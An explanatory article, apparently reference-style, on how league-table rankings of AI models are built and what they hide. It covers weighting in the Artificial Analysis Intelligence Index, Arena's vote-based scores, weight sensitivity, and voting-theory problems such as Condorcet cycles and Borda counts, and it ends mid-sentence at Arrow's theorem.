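# League-table rankings of AI models: what a single order hides and when it still helps a decision

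## What a ranking of AI models is and how it is made

A ranking of AI models, or league table, lists models in a single order from best to worst. The models are the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companies release them faster than most people can try them. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the log of a website where the public votes on AI answers, records newly listed models on 17 of the first 26 days of October 2026. With a ranking, readers can look at the top of the list and leave most of the testing to someone else.

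Most people see rankings on a leaderboard, a public page that its owner updates regularly. The ranking is often based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A metric is one quantity that a tester measures on a task, such as accuracy, time or cost.

### From models to an order

Making a ranking takes seven steps: choose the models, choose the tasks, run the models on the tasks, score the results, combine the scores, sort them, and display the order. Several of these steps can change the order on their own.

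According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies test unreleased versions of their models on Arena under code names, and a version gets a public rank only if the company releases it and it meets Arena's rules.

The choice of tasks can move a model several places. On 22 November 2026, Arena's (2026) general text table ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 fifth and the older Claude Opus 4.7, at its high effort setting, tenth. In Arena's table for that day that counts only votes on software and IT prompts, about a third of the total, Opus 4.7 was fifth and Opus 5.5 ninth.

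Testers must set the conditions under which the models run. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of an independent testing firm, allows models up to 500 turns per task in its test of office work, but no internet access. A model that is good at looking things up may do worse under those rules than in daily use.

Scoring also involves judgment, though it looks like the most objective step. Until October 2026, Arena graded how well models use a computer's command line by counting the turns they needed to recover from an error. A model got no credit for making no errors. Arena then switched to counting failures per command, changed how it detected failures at the same time, and reported that many models had shifted.

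The next step is to combine the scores, and the obvious method is an average, with or without weights. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) points out that an average assumes the scores are commensurate, meaning that one can sensibly trade a point on one test against a point on another. If they are not, one can count wins, ties and losses between models, or work with rankings. Once each model has a single score, sorting is mechanical, and the last decision is what to print beside the names.

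### What combining and sorting throw away

A toy example shows what goes missing. Suppose a tester runs three models on two metrics and takes the plain average.

| Model | Coding tasks solved | Document questions answered correctly | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70 | 1 |
| B | 70% | 68% | 69 | 2 |
| C | 20% | 80% | 50 | 3 |

Averaging reduces six scores to three and hides which tasks each model is good at. Model A averages 70, but so would a model that scores 70% on both metrics, or one that solves 40% of the coding tasks and answers every document question. Model C ranks last although it is the best of the three with documents, so it would be the best choice for a law office that only wants document questions answered.

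Sorting then turns the three averages into the positions 1, 2 and 3, which also removes the sizes of the gaps. A leads B by one point and B leads C by nineteen, but both gaps become one place. The positions are ordinal, so they show which model is higher but not by how much. A change in the scores affects the ranking only if it changes their order. C's average could fall from 50 to 5 and C would still be third, while B would move into first by gaining just over one point.

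Scores are not always better than ranks, because a gap of nineteen points is meaningful only if the points themselves are. If the first half of a test's questions are easy and the rest are nearly impossible, going from 50 to 55 is a much greater achievement than going from 45 to 50, and the order may be the only part of the result that deserves much trust. Ranks discard the units, which loses useful information when the units are meaningful but helps when they are arbitrary.

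Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index that averages four categories of tests with equal weight. In a snapshot from early November 2026, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka recorded a total of 26.0 for Mistral Large 4. Its category scores were 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The total is a correct average, but it is more than five points away from every category score.

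A large gap in rank can reflect a small difference in how often voters prefer one model to another. In late November, Arena's text table had Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and the fifteenth model at 1,493. On the Elo scale used for these scores, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. By that formula, the leader should win about 51 of every 100 votes against the second-place model, which is 7 points behind, and about 55 of every 100 against the fifteenth.

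A good display can restore some of the information that a ranking leaves out. Arena shows the score and the median cost per task next to each rank, along with a chart of the best score available at each cost. But people tend to repeat only the rank, because it fits into a headline or a sales pitch.

### Three kinds of table

The rankings in use in late 2026 come in three main kinds, which differ mostly in where the scores come from.

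The simplest ranking is a table for a single benchmark. GDP.pdf, a test built by Surge AI, has 100 tasks in ten fields, in which models answer questions about long professional documents totaling 4,592 pages. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 33.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 28.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 26.2%. Graders check the answers against 1,275 criteria, roughly 13 per task, and a task counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria. A single-benchmark table is fairly easy to interpret because it is narrow, but this one still combines results, since each percentage pools ten fields in which a model may not be equally strong.

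A composite index is a weighted average of several benchmark scores. The current version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, 5.0.1, combines nine tests, including GDP.pdf. They range from 40 hard science problems to 3,000 general knowledge questions. A program checks the results of some tests, another AI model grades the answers in others, and the office-work test is scored by comparing pairs of submissions. The index is mainly text-based and in English; the firm tests other languages and speech separately. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, but is confident that no other existing metric is a more useful synthesis for comparing models. The firm is not a neutral judge of its own product, and even if it is right, the index can still be a poor guide to a particular purchase.

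The third kind of ranking uses human votes between two answers. The main example is Arena, formerly called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a prompt and receives two answers from models whose names the site hides. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the visitor votes for the better answer, and the site then reveals the names. Votes cast with the names visible do not count. A statistical formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into one score per AI model. By 22 November 2026, the text table was based on 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models. Arena has no answer key or fixed list of tasks, so the table measures which answers visitors prefer for the prompts they type.

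The voting table has since become more complicated. Since May 2026 Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into a contest between two models. These votes tend to favour the answer on the left and models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat, so Arena corrects for both biases. In July it announced AutoEval, which gives a new model a calibrated score before enough people have voted. Since June it has also run a separate table for agents, which are models that carry out longer jobs with tools. That table scores agents on users' behaviour, such as whether they download the file the agent made or ask it to try again. In August Arena (2026), whose business is leaderboards, added task categories and costs to the agent table, explaining that a single agent leaderboard based on performance alone was no longer sufficient.

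### Where league tables came from

The difficulties with rankings are older than AI models. In the 1990s the British government published examination results for each school, and newspapers turned such figures into rankings. The same was happening to hospitals. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, the statisticians Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) asked how much of such a ranking the data could support.

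They began with results from A-levels, the examinations British pupils take at about 18, at the non-selective state schools in one local authority. Using two years of data, they could distinguish one school from the six highest and another from the four highest, but they could not distinguish the remaining schools from one another. They could not distinguish any of the schools by their changes from one year to the next.

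A fairer comparison has to allow for the pupils a school takes in, so they also used an analysis of 325 schools and colleges and 21,654 students that adjusted for earlier examination results. For students with middling earlier results, the correlation between a school's raw average and its adjusted score was only 0.59, and some schools with low averages did well after the adjustment. Even then, about two-thirds of all pairs of schools were too close to separate. They concluded that a table of this kind can be used to pick out schools at the extremes for a closer look, but should not be a final judgment on any one of them.

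Two other points in Goldstein and Spiegelhalter apply to AI with little change. First, if one school does better with weak pupils and another with strong ones, neither is simply the better school. The same is true of models A and C in the toy table. Second, institutions change their behaviour when they are measured. The paper cites reports that Californian hospitals tended to discharge patients early so that later deaths would not appear in their figures.

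In *Measuring success*, Foley and Goldstein (2012) found that league tables were still widely used in health, policing and education despite the criticism, and were still highly contentious. The tables helped to decide which schools and hospitals counted as failing.

For decades, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo recount, AI researchers usually tested one system on one problem, such as draughts in the 1950s and later chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Go. Success at one game shows little about performance at another, so researchers began to assemble collections of problems and had to decide how to combine the results. GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks released in 2018, averaged the scores and ranked systems on a public leaderboard. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, was meant to keep more of the detail, so it reported seven metrics, including accuracy,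 fairness and efficiency, across a range of uses. It still ranked models by mean win rate, the average share of rivals that a model beats.

Chatbot Arena launched on 24 April 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *Arena (AI platform)*. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that set out its design, argued that a crowd of visitors, unlike a fixed test, can supply fresh and varied prompts that reflect real use.

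The statistical warnings spread less widely than the tables. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025) summarises a review of 445 AI benchmarks, in which only 16% of the studies used statistical methods when they compared models. In the rest, a reader cannot tell from the comparison whether a lead is more than luck.

### Who reads the tables

People use the same ranking to make different decisions. A company buying access to a model wants to know which one will do its work at a price it can afford. A programmer building a product wants to know the same thing, but usually also needs the model to be fast enough. The firms that make the models use benchmark scores to see what to fix and to market their models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands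 of dollars on computing to get a high score on the ARC-AGI benchmark.

Journalists need to report what has changed, and a new first place is an easy story to write, but they can report more than the rank. When Claude Fable 5 took first place in an earlier version of the Intelligence Index with 64.9 points, the technology news site The Decoder led with the price, reporting a gain of 5.7% over the previous Claude model for double the cost. Investors look at the same table for signs of which company is pulling ahead and whether its lead will last, so the trend over several releases matters more to them than the order on one day.

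Governments may not need to rank models at all. The European Union's AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues describe it, relies on benchmarks to help classify which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. This classification depends on whether a model crosses a threshold, and the same ranking could have ten models above the threshold or none.

These differences between readers would hardly matter for some sets of scores. If model A had beaten B, and B had beaten C, on both coding and documents, the law office and a software firm would agree on the order, and no choice of weights could change it. With the scores in the toy table they disagree, and averaging produces an order by a rule that neither of them chose. What must be true of the models, the tests and the readers for one order to be a fair summary?

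## How weighting turns many test scores into one number

Weights set the exchange rate between tests. If a coding test carries 15% of an index and a document test carries 5%, one point on the coding test is worth three points on the document test. When two models each win some of the tests, the weights can determine which model ranks higher. Artificial Analysis publishes every weight in its Intelligence Index, along with many of the scores, so anyone can work out how much the order depends on the weights.

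### Version 5 of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October 2026. The formula is a weighted average:

Index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a model's score on one test, from 0 to 100. Each w is the weight of that test, and the weights add up to 1. A score of 60 on a test with a weight of 0.15 adds 9 points to the model's index, which is the sum of its weighted scores on all the tests. The nine tests fall into four categories, each with 25% of the total weight.

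| Category | Test | What the models do | Weight | Leader at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (1812 Elo points) |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Run workflows across simulated business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon (78%) |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full (33%) |
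| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change real open-source software | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (46%) |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical jobs through a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro (67%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Do research jobs through a command line | 15% | GPT-6 Astra (63%) |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% | GPT-6 Astra (72%) |
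| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Recall facts, or admit not knowing them | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 (48) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer expert-level questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 (68%) |

The formula uses two separate scores from AA-Omniscience. Accuracy has a weight of 10%, and the rate at which a model avoids guessing has a weight of 5%. The 48 in the table is a net score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones. The formula excludes price, which Artificial Analysis reports separately.

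Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Six models led at least one of the nine tests, and some of them ranked far below the top of the index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but a total of 46. It trailed Opus 5.5 by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 16 on CritPt. After weighting, those gaps account for about 8.5 of the 12 points between their totals.

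Leading a test also adds little to a model's index when the test has a small weight and low scores. Meta's Muse Wonder Full had the best result on GDP.pdf, but its score of 33% at a weight of 5% gives it a lead of only 1.65 index points from that test, even over a model that failed every task.

The launch order changed in November, when Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65. Some of the leads on single tests have also changed. Gemini 4 Carbon is now ahead of Opus 5.5, with 54 points to 48, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* table. Kimi K3.1 Pro still leads Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* table with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, with 64.1%.

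### How little weight it takes to change the order

The launch figures include scores for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on four tests. These tests carry half of the index's weight, so doubling each test's weight brings the total to 100% and keeps their proportions.

| Test | Weight, doubled | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 30% | 46 | 42 | −4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 30% | 59 | 63 | +4 |
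| HLE-Diamond | 20% | 68 | 64 | −4 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 20% | 61 | 72 | +11 |

Astra averages 58.7 on these tests and Opus 5.5 averages 57.3, so Astra leads on this half of the index, although Opus leads on the whole. Each model scores higher on two tests, but Astra has the higher average because of its large margin in physics.

Now suppose someone cares a little less about physics and a little more about software. Every percentage point of weight that moves from CritPt to FrontierCode cuts Astra's lead by 0.15 points, because Astra loses some credit for an 11-point advantage and takes on more of a 4-point disadvantage. After about 9.3 percentage points, the lead is gone. Other choices give other results:

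| Weights: FrontierCode / Terminal-Bench-Science / HLE-Diamond / CritPt | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 20 / 20 (the index's proportions) | 57.3 | 58.7 |
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 58.5 | 60.3 |
| 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| 30 / 50 / 20 / 0 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| 30 / 20 / 40 / 10 | 58.9 | 58.0 |

Each of these weightings is plausible, and a software firm might well choose the third. The fourth moves all of the physics test's weight to the other science test, which makes the two models tie.

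Artificial Analysis rounds most of the scores to whole points, so the 1.4-point lead could be off by as much as a point either way. Astra's 72 on CritPt also comes from its high effort setting, while the other seven scores come from the maximum setting. If Astra scored 65 on CritPt at maximum effort, the two models would tie under the index's own proportions.

Moving about 6.7 percentage points of the full index's weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would erase a one-point lead for Opus 5.5. FrontierCode's weight would then be about 8% and CritPt's about 17%. Because the published totals of 58 and 57 are rounded, the true lead could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points, and the required shift anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 percentage points. A smaller shift might be enough between a different pair of tests, among those without published scores for both models.

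### The sign-flip radius

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, turns this calculation into a general measure. The paper, from September, defines the sign-flip radius as the smallest change in weights that removes one model's lead over another:

ρ = the minimum of Σ|πᵢ − wᵢ|, over all weights π for which Σπᵢdᵢ ≤ 0

Here w stands for the current weights, π for the new ones and d for the leader's margin on each test, which is negative where the leader is behind. The new weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. We find the radius by moving weight from the test where the leader's margin is largest to the test where the rival does best against the leader, until the lead disappears. If the first test runs out of weight before then, we take weight from the test with the next largest margin.

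When weight moves from one test to another, the formula counts both the loss and the gain. Moving 9.3 percentage points therefore gives a radius of about 0.19 for Astra's lead on the four tests. If the leader is ahead on every test, no set of weights can remove its lead, and the radius is infinite.

The radius is a distance, and whether it is short enough to matter depends on the reader, so a small radius does not mean that the order is probably wrong. Someone with no use for physics would take all 20 percentage points away from CritPt, twice the shift needed to change the order in the example. A physicist would add weight to CritPt, which would put Astra further ahead.

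Many pairs of models are too far apart for weights to matter much. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scores 32 points in the index, trails Opus 5.5 by 18 points on FrontierCode and 46 on Terminal-Bench-Science, so no split of weight between those two tests would put it ahead.

Huang designed the radius for groups of tasks inside a benchmark, where weights are easier to overlook. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software problems from 12 code repositories. Its score weights each problem equally, so a repository that supplies more problems counts for more. Huang recalculated the scores of 134 systems with each repository weighted equally. One score changed by 12 points. Among the top ten systems, 31 of the 45 pairwise gaps changed by at least two points. A system built on Claude 4.5 Opus had led one built on ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code by 79.2% to 78.8%, but trailed it by 76.8% to 78.0% after the change.

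That shows clearly how scores depend on weights, but it is weaker evidence that the weights produced a wrong order. Once Huang allowed for chance, most of the 45 pairs were too close to rank, and only one counted as a case where the choice of weights changed the conclusion. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out on websites, giving the component benchmarks equal weight lowered every agent's score but did not change their order. The same agent also stayed first under all 1,000 of Huang's small random changes to those weights.

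### Weights that the table does not list

A test's influence on the index depends on both its published weight and how far apart the models' scores are. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the best model scores 63% and most of the open-weight models that Artificial Analysis tried score below 10%. (An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download.) At a weight of 15%, that gap becomes about 8 index points. If every model scored between 60% and 62%, the same weight would separate them by at most 0.3 points.

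The publisher influences that spread by choosing a scale. AA-Briefcase produces Elo points, which the formula cannot add to percentages. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page, the firm subtracts 500 from the Elo score, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's 1,812 points become 0.656, or 65.6 on the index's scale. A lead of 100 Elo points becomes 5 points on that scale, which adds 0.75 points to the index at the test's 15% weight. If the firm divided by 1,500 instead, the same lead would add a full point, and the table would still show a weight of 15%. Artificial Analysis has reserved the right to change these numbers as models improve.

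The choice of questions has a similar effect. CritPt v2 has 70 problems, and the index uses the 40 that remain after removing those that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Removing them makes sense because a problem that every strong model solves cannot separate strong models, but it also widens the gaps. If Opus 5.5 and Astra both solve all 30 of the removed problems, their 11-point gap on the hard subset shrinks to 6.3 points on the full set. Astra's lead in the four-test example would then fall from 1.4 points to about 0.5, with the weights unchanged.

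Adding tests can change the balance too. In an index that counts every test equally, two coding tests give coding twice the influence of one. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, measured the effect on scores that AI developers had reported for 354 models and settings on 148 benchmarks. They listed some benchmarks several times, with identical scores, and recalculated the ranking. Under equal weights, the entries moved by 1.95 places on average.

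To fix this, Lin and Lin compare the written descriptions of the benchmarks and give less weight to any benchmark that resembles many others. Two identical benchmarks that resemble no others share the weight of one. This cut the average movement to 0.63 places, but the ranking predicted results on benchmarks left out of the calculation only about as well as the equally weighted one did. Using more benchmarks improved prediction. When Lin and Lin replaced ten tests from an old version of the Intelligence Index with their whole collection, the average correlation between their ranking and the rankings on left-out benchmarks rose from 0.804 to 0.839. A short list of tests is easier to run and explain, but it leaves out useful evidence.

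Artificial Analysis limits the duplication problem by fixing each category at 25% of the index, so a third coding test would take its weight from the other two coding tests. The index can still count the same skill in more than one category. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is in coding and Terminal-Bench-Science is in science, but both require a model to use a command line, and together they make up a quarter of the index. Factual recall gets 10% from AA-Omniscience accuracy and about 5% more from the half of HLE-Diamond that tests knowledge.

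### What a 5% weight does to guessing

In AA-Omniscience, models may decline to answer a question. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, which also include partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. The index includes 100% minus this rate, with a weight of 5%.

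Hallucination rates vary widely among leading models. Gemini 4 Argon's is 4% and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11%, while Artificial Analysis put GPT-6.2 Astra's at 59% in November. Claude Fable 5.1 has the best accuracy in the table, answering 68% of the questions correctly, but its net score of 46 implies that it answers about 22% incorrectly, which would make its hallucination rate roughly 69%.

The difference between 4% and 59% changes the index by 2.75 points, as much as an 18-point lead on FrontierCode. A programmer who tests every answer may find that weighting reasonable. A lawyer who asks which court decided a case gains nothing from the FrontierCode lead, and may not be able to use a model that guesses on most of the questions it cannot answer. The risk also depends on how much the model knows, because a model that knows more has fewer occasions to guess. Fable 5.1 would give about 22 wrong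 answers per 100 questions, compared with 25 for a model that knew half the answers and guessed wrongly on half of the rest.

Knowing facts and holding back when unsure are separate abilities. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, while Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%. Adding accuracy and caution into one total hides which of them a model has.

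Still, a 5% weight is enough to matter in a close race. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra's hallucination rate was 51% on the older version of the test, against 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol on the index, and the lower hallucination rate, weighted at 5%, accounted for about 2 of those points.

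A weighted average lets strength on any test make up for weakness on any other. Some tests in the index don't allow this within their own scoring. On AutomationBench-AA, a model that breaks one of a task's safety rules gets zero for that task, however much of the work it finished. On FrontierCode, a change that fails a single blocking check gets zero. The index has no such rule across tests. Raising the weight on guessing would increase the penalty for it, but changing the weight cannot set a firm limit, such as keeping guessing below 10%.

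### Why scores from different versions do not compare

A new version of an index can change the scores even when the models stay the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 66 on 1 September. Eight days later it had 53, level with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* page has since listed it at 50, while Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists Astra seven points higher, at 57.

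| Date in 2026 | Version | First place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
| 6 August | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 |
| 1 September | 4.1 series | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| 9 September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| 27 October | 5.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 |

Plotted on one chart, these scores would make the best AI models appear to have become much worse in the second week of September. A similar drop occurred at the start of the year. According to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 replaced the previous version.

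Gaps between models change as well. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in version 4.3, but the gap was 12 points in version 5. The 12-point gap depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, although Moonshot had not released its weights at the launch. The best two models that people could already download scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader.

The tests changed a great deal between versions 4.3 and 5 of the index. According to the weights Artificial Analysis published, version 5 dropped three tests that had made up 25% of the index and cut GDP.pdf from 10% to 5%. That freed 30% for two new tests, FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science. Another 35% went to revised versions of older tests, including the hard subset of CritPt, and the remaining 35% stayed with the same tests.

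The new and revised tests include those on which open-weight models do worst. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, 29 points behind the leader, and it is 31 points behind on HLE-Diamond. The 12-point gap may still be real. When leading models get close to the maximum score on an easy test, their scores can't differ much, and a harder test may reveal a difference that was there all along. But because the size of the gap depends on which tests are used, and the tests changed, it would be a mistake to say that open-weight models fell 9 points further behind in October.

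Small revisions can be harmless. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade some of the answers, and the order stayed largely the same while scores rose slightly. Readers cannot tell from a number alone whether a revision was harmless or drastic, so a score should be reported with its version and date. Raschka, who tracks the index for a gallery of model designs, keeps the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 side by side without mixing them. As of 2 November, only 15 of Raschka's 110 entries had a version 5 total, so the new scores could not yet replace the old ones for most comparisons.

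Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 for comparisons over time. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates test difficulty and model ability together. This can place a model that took an easy test and one that took a hard test on the same scale, if enough other models' results link the two tests.

### The case for fixed weights

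If every set of weights favours some model, one response is to let everyone choose their own. This is often sensible for someone who knows what job they need a model to do. But in published results, it would let any company whose model leads one test put all the weight on that test and claim to have the best model. Five companies could each have done so on 27 October. Fixed weights prevent this and give people a common figure to argue about. Because the weights are public, a reader who disagrees with them can recalculate the total wherever the separate scores are available.

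The main protection against manipulation is fixing the weights before a new model arrives. Shifting the weights by a few percentage points can reverse the order of two models with close scores, so a publisher who chose weights after seeing the results could favour one model with weights that looked reasonable. This is possible only at a revision, when the publisher can calculate the ranking under any weights it is considering. Equally weighted categories and round numbers make manipulation harder because they leave fewer choices, and nothing in the published record suggests that Artificial Analysis has tried it.

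Model makers could also tailor their models to the tests. Artificial Analysis has responded by moving weight to tests whose questions or answers it keeps private. These tests' share of the index rose from 20% in version 4.1 to 40% in 4.2, 45% in 4.3 and 60% in 5. But outsiders cannot check private questions for errors or judge whether their own work resembles them.

Such an index is not always stable. Artificial Analysis (2026) held back updates through several major model launches to keep its index steady. On 4 September it released version 4.2, saying that the fast pace of new models required an immediate change. In that version, Fable 5.1 was first and Astra second. By 9 September the firm was using version 4.3, which kept the category weights but replaced two of the tests, and the two models were tied. The firm had good reasons to revise, including tests that had become too easy and tests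 that companies could game, but version 4.2 lasted less than a week, at a time when people were comparing two new models.

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes with different weights for fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The legal index covers legal knowledge, work with long documents and avoiding hallucination, but not coding. Artificial Analysis bases the weights on how often each ability comes up in a field's real tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to business knowledge, 30% to longer office tasks and 20% to reasoning. These weights have a justification that a general index lacks, because they are based on particular work. But they are set for an average accountant, and one who reads contracts all day would need different weights.

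## What happens when rankings on several measures are combined by voting

The Intelligence Index puts all its scores on the same 0-to-100 range, so they can at least be added. Accuracy, response time and price have no common unit. Anyone who wants to add an accuracy of 65% to a response time of 0.49 seconds must first decide how many points of accuracy a second is worth.

A tester can combine ranks instead of scores by sorting the models separately by accuracy, time and price, then merging the three orders into one. This requires knowing only which model did better on each metric, but it discards the size of the gaps between models. Elections in which voters rank candidates work in much the same way, so researchers have borrowed tools from social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into a joint decision. The models are the candidates, and the voters can be metrics,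 tasks or users who want different things.

### A majority that goes round in a circle

The simplest rule is pairwise majority. For each pair of models, the one that does better on more metrics ranks higher.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tried this rule on HELM's results for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. The data covers 23 older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Nobody should choose a model today from these figures, but they show clearly how the voting rules behave. In the subject Formal Logic, three of the models finished in these orders, where lower is better for time and length:

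| Place | Accuracy | Time | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 seconds) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
| 3 | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49 seconds) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each metric's ranking is sound on its own, but the majority results form a cycle, so no single ranking can agree with all of them. Whichever model is placed first, another beats it on two of the three metrics. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

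The example also shows that a vote ignores the size of each lead. A byte is one character here, so GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on length by about a sixth of a character. That counts as much as GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy. Without the length column there would be no cycle. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on both remaining metrics, and GPT-4 is more accurate but slower than either.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. That figure overstates how common cycles are, because they searched every trio of models on every set of three metrics out of six. Another of their tests gives a better idea of the frequency. They tried 83 sets of three to nine models on each subject, with accuracy, time and length as the metrics. Pairwise majority produced a ranking without cycles in 3,825 of 4,731 cases, or 81%.

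### How a new model can reverse two others

Mean win rate, the rule behind HELM's original table, cannot produce a cycle, because it gives each model a number and numbers can always be sorted. It is equivalent to a method that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed for elections in 1781. In a Borda count with m models, the model in place r gets m − r points, one for each rival it beats. Dividing by the number of rivals turns the average number of points into a win rate:

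mean win rate = (m − average rank) / (m − 1)

Mean win rate, Borda count and average rank give the same order as long as every model has a result on every metric. On Formal Logic, they give a three-way tie because each model comes first once, second once and third once, so each has an average rank of 2 and a win rate of 50%.

The weakness of this rule is that a model's number depends on which other models are in the table. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in High School World History, ranked them by average rank on accuracy, time and length, and then added Llama-2.

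| Place | Before | After adding Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4-0613 |
| 2 | GPT-4-1106 | GPT-4-1106 |
| 3 | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen1.5 |
| 4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 5 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |

Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 other models, so adding it didn't change their accuracy ranks. But it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Opus down a place on time and left GPT-3.5 where it was. Opus fell from third to fifth in the combined ranking, although neither its own results nor GPT-3.5's had changed. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one of the 105 pairs of models reversed order in this way.

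*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. Nine tasks serve as the voters. The table starts with models P, Q and R, and then S is added.

| Number of tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

At first each model faces two rivals on each of nine tasks, for a total of 18 contests. P and Q win 10 each and R wins 7. When S is added, each model has 27 contests, and Q wins 19, P 16, S 10 and R 9. Adding S breaks the tie in Q's favor because Q beats S on all nine tasks, while P beats S on only six. The order of P and Q is unchanged on every task, and P still beats Q on six of the nine.

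Under pairwise majority, S would not affect the comparison between P and Q, and P would win by 6 to 3 both before and after. But the method would produce a cycle, because P beats Q, Q beats R by 7 to 2, and R beats P by 5 to 4.

Mean win rate's treatment of these results can be defended. On the three tasks where Q beats P, both S and R finish between them, while on the six tasks where P beats Q, the two are next to each other. That is some evidence that Q wins by more when it wins, and mean win rate reflects this because it counts the models that finish between them. But that count depends on which models happen to be in the table. If a company releases five nearly identical models, they can add five places to the gap between two other models on any task where they finish between them.

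HELM's own tables will no longer change in this way, because Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) stopped adding evaluations to them on 1 June 2026, according to its *Maintenance Mode Policy*. The center had also used plain averages in some later tables, such as *HELM Arabic* (2025), which gives its best open-weight model a mean score of 0.786.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can avoid every problem of this kind. If there are at least three models and at least two metrics, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

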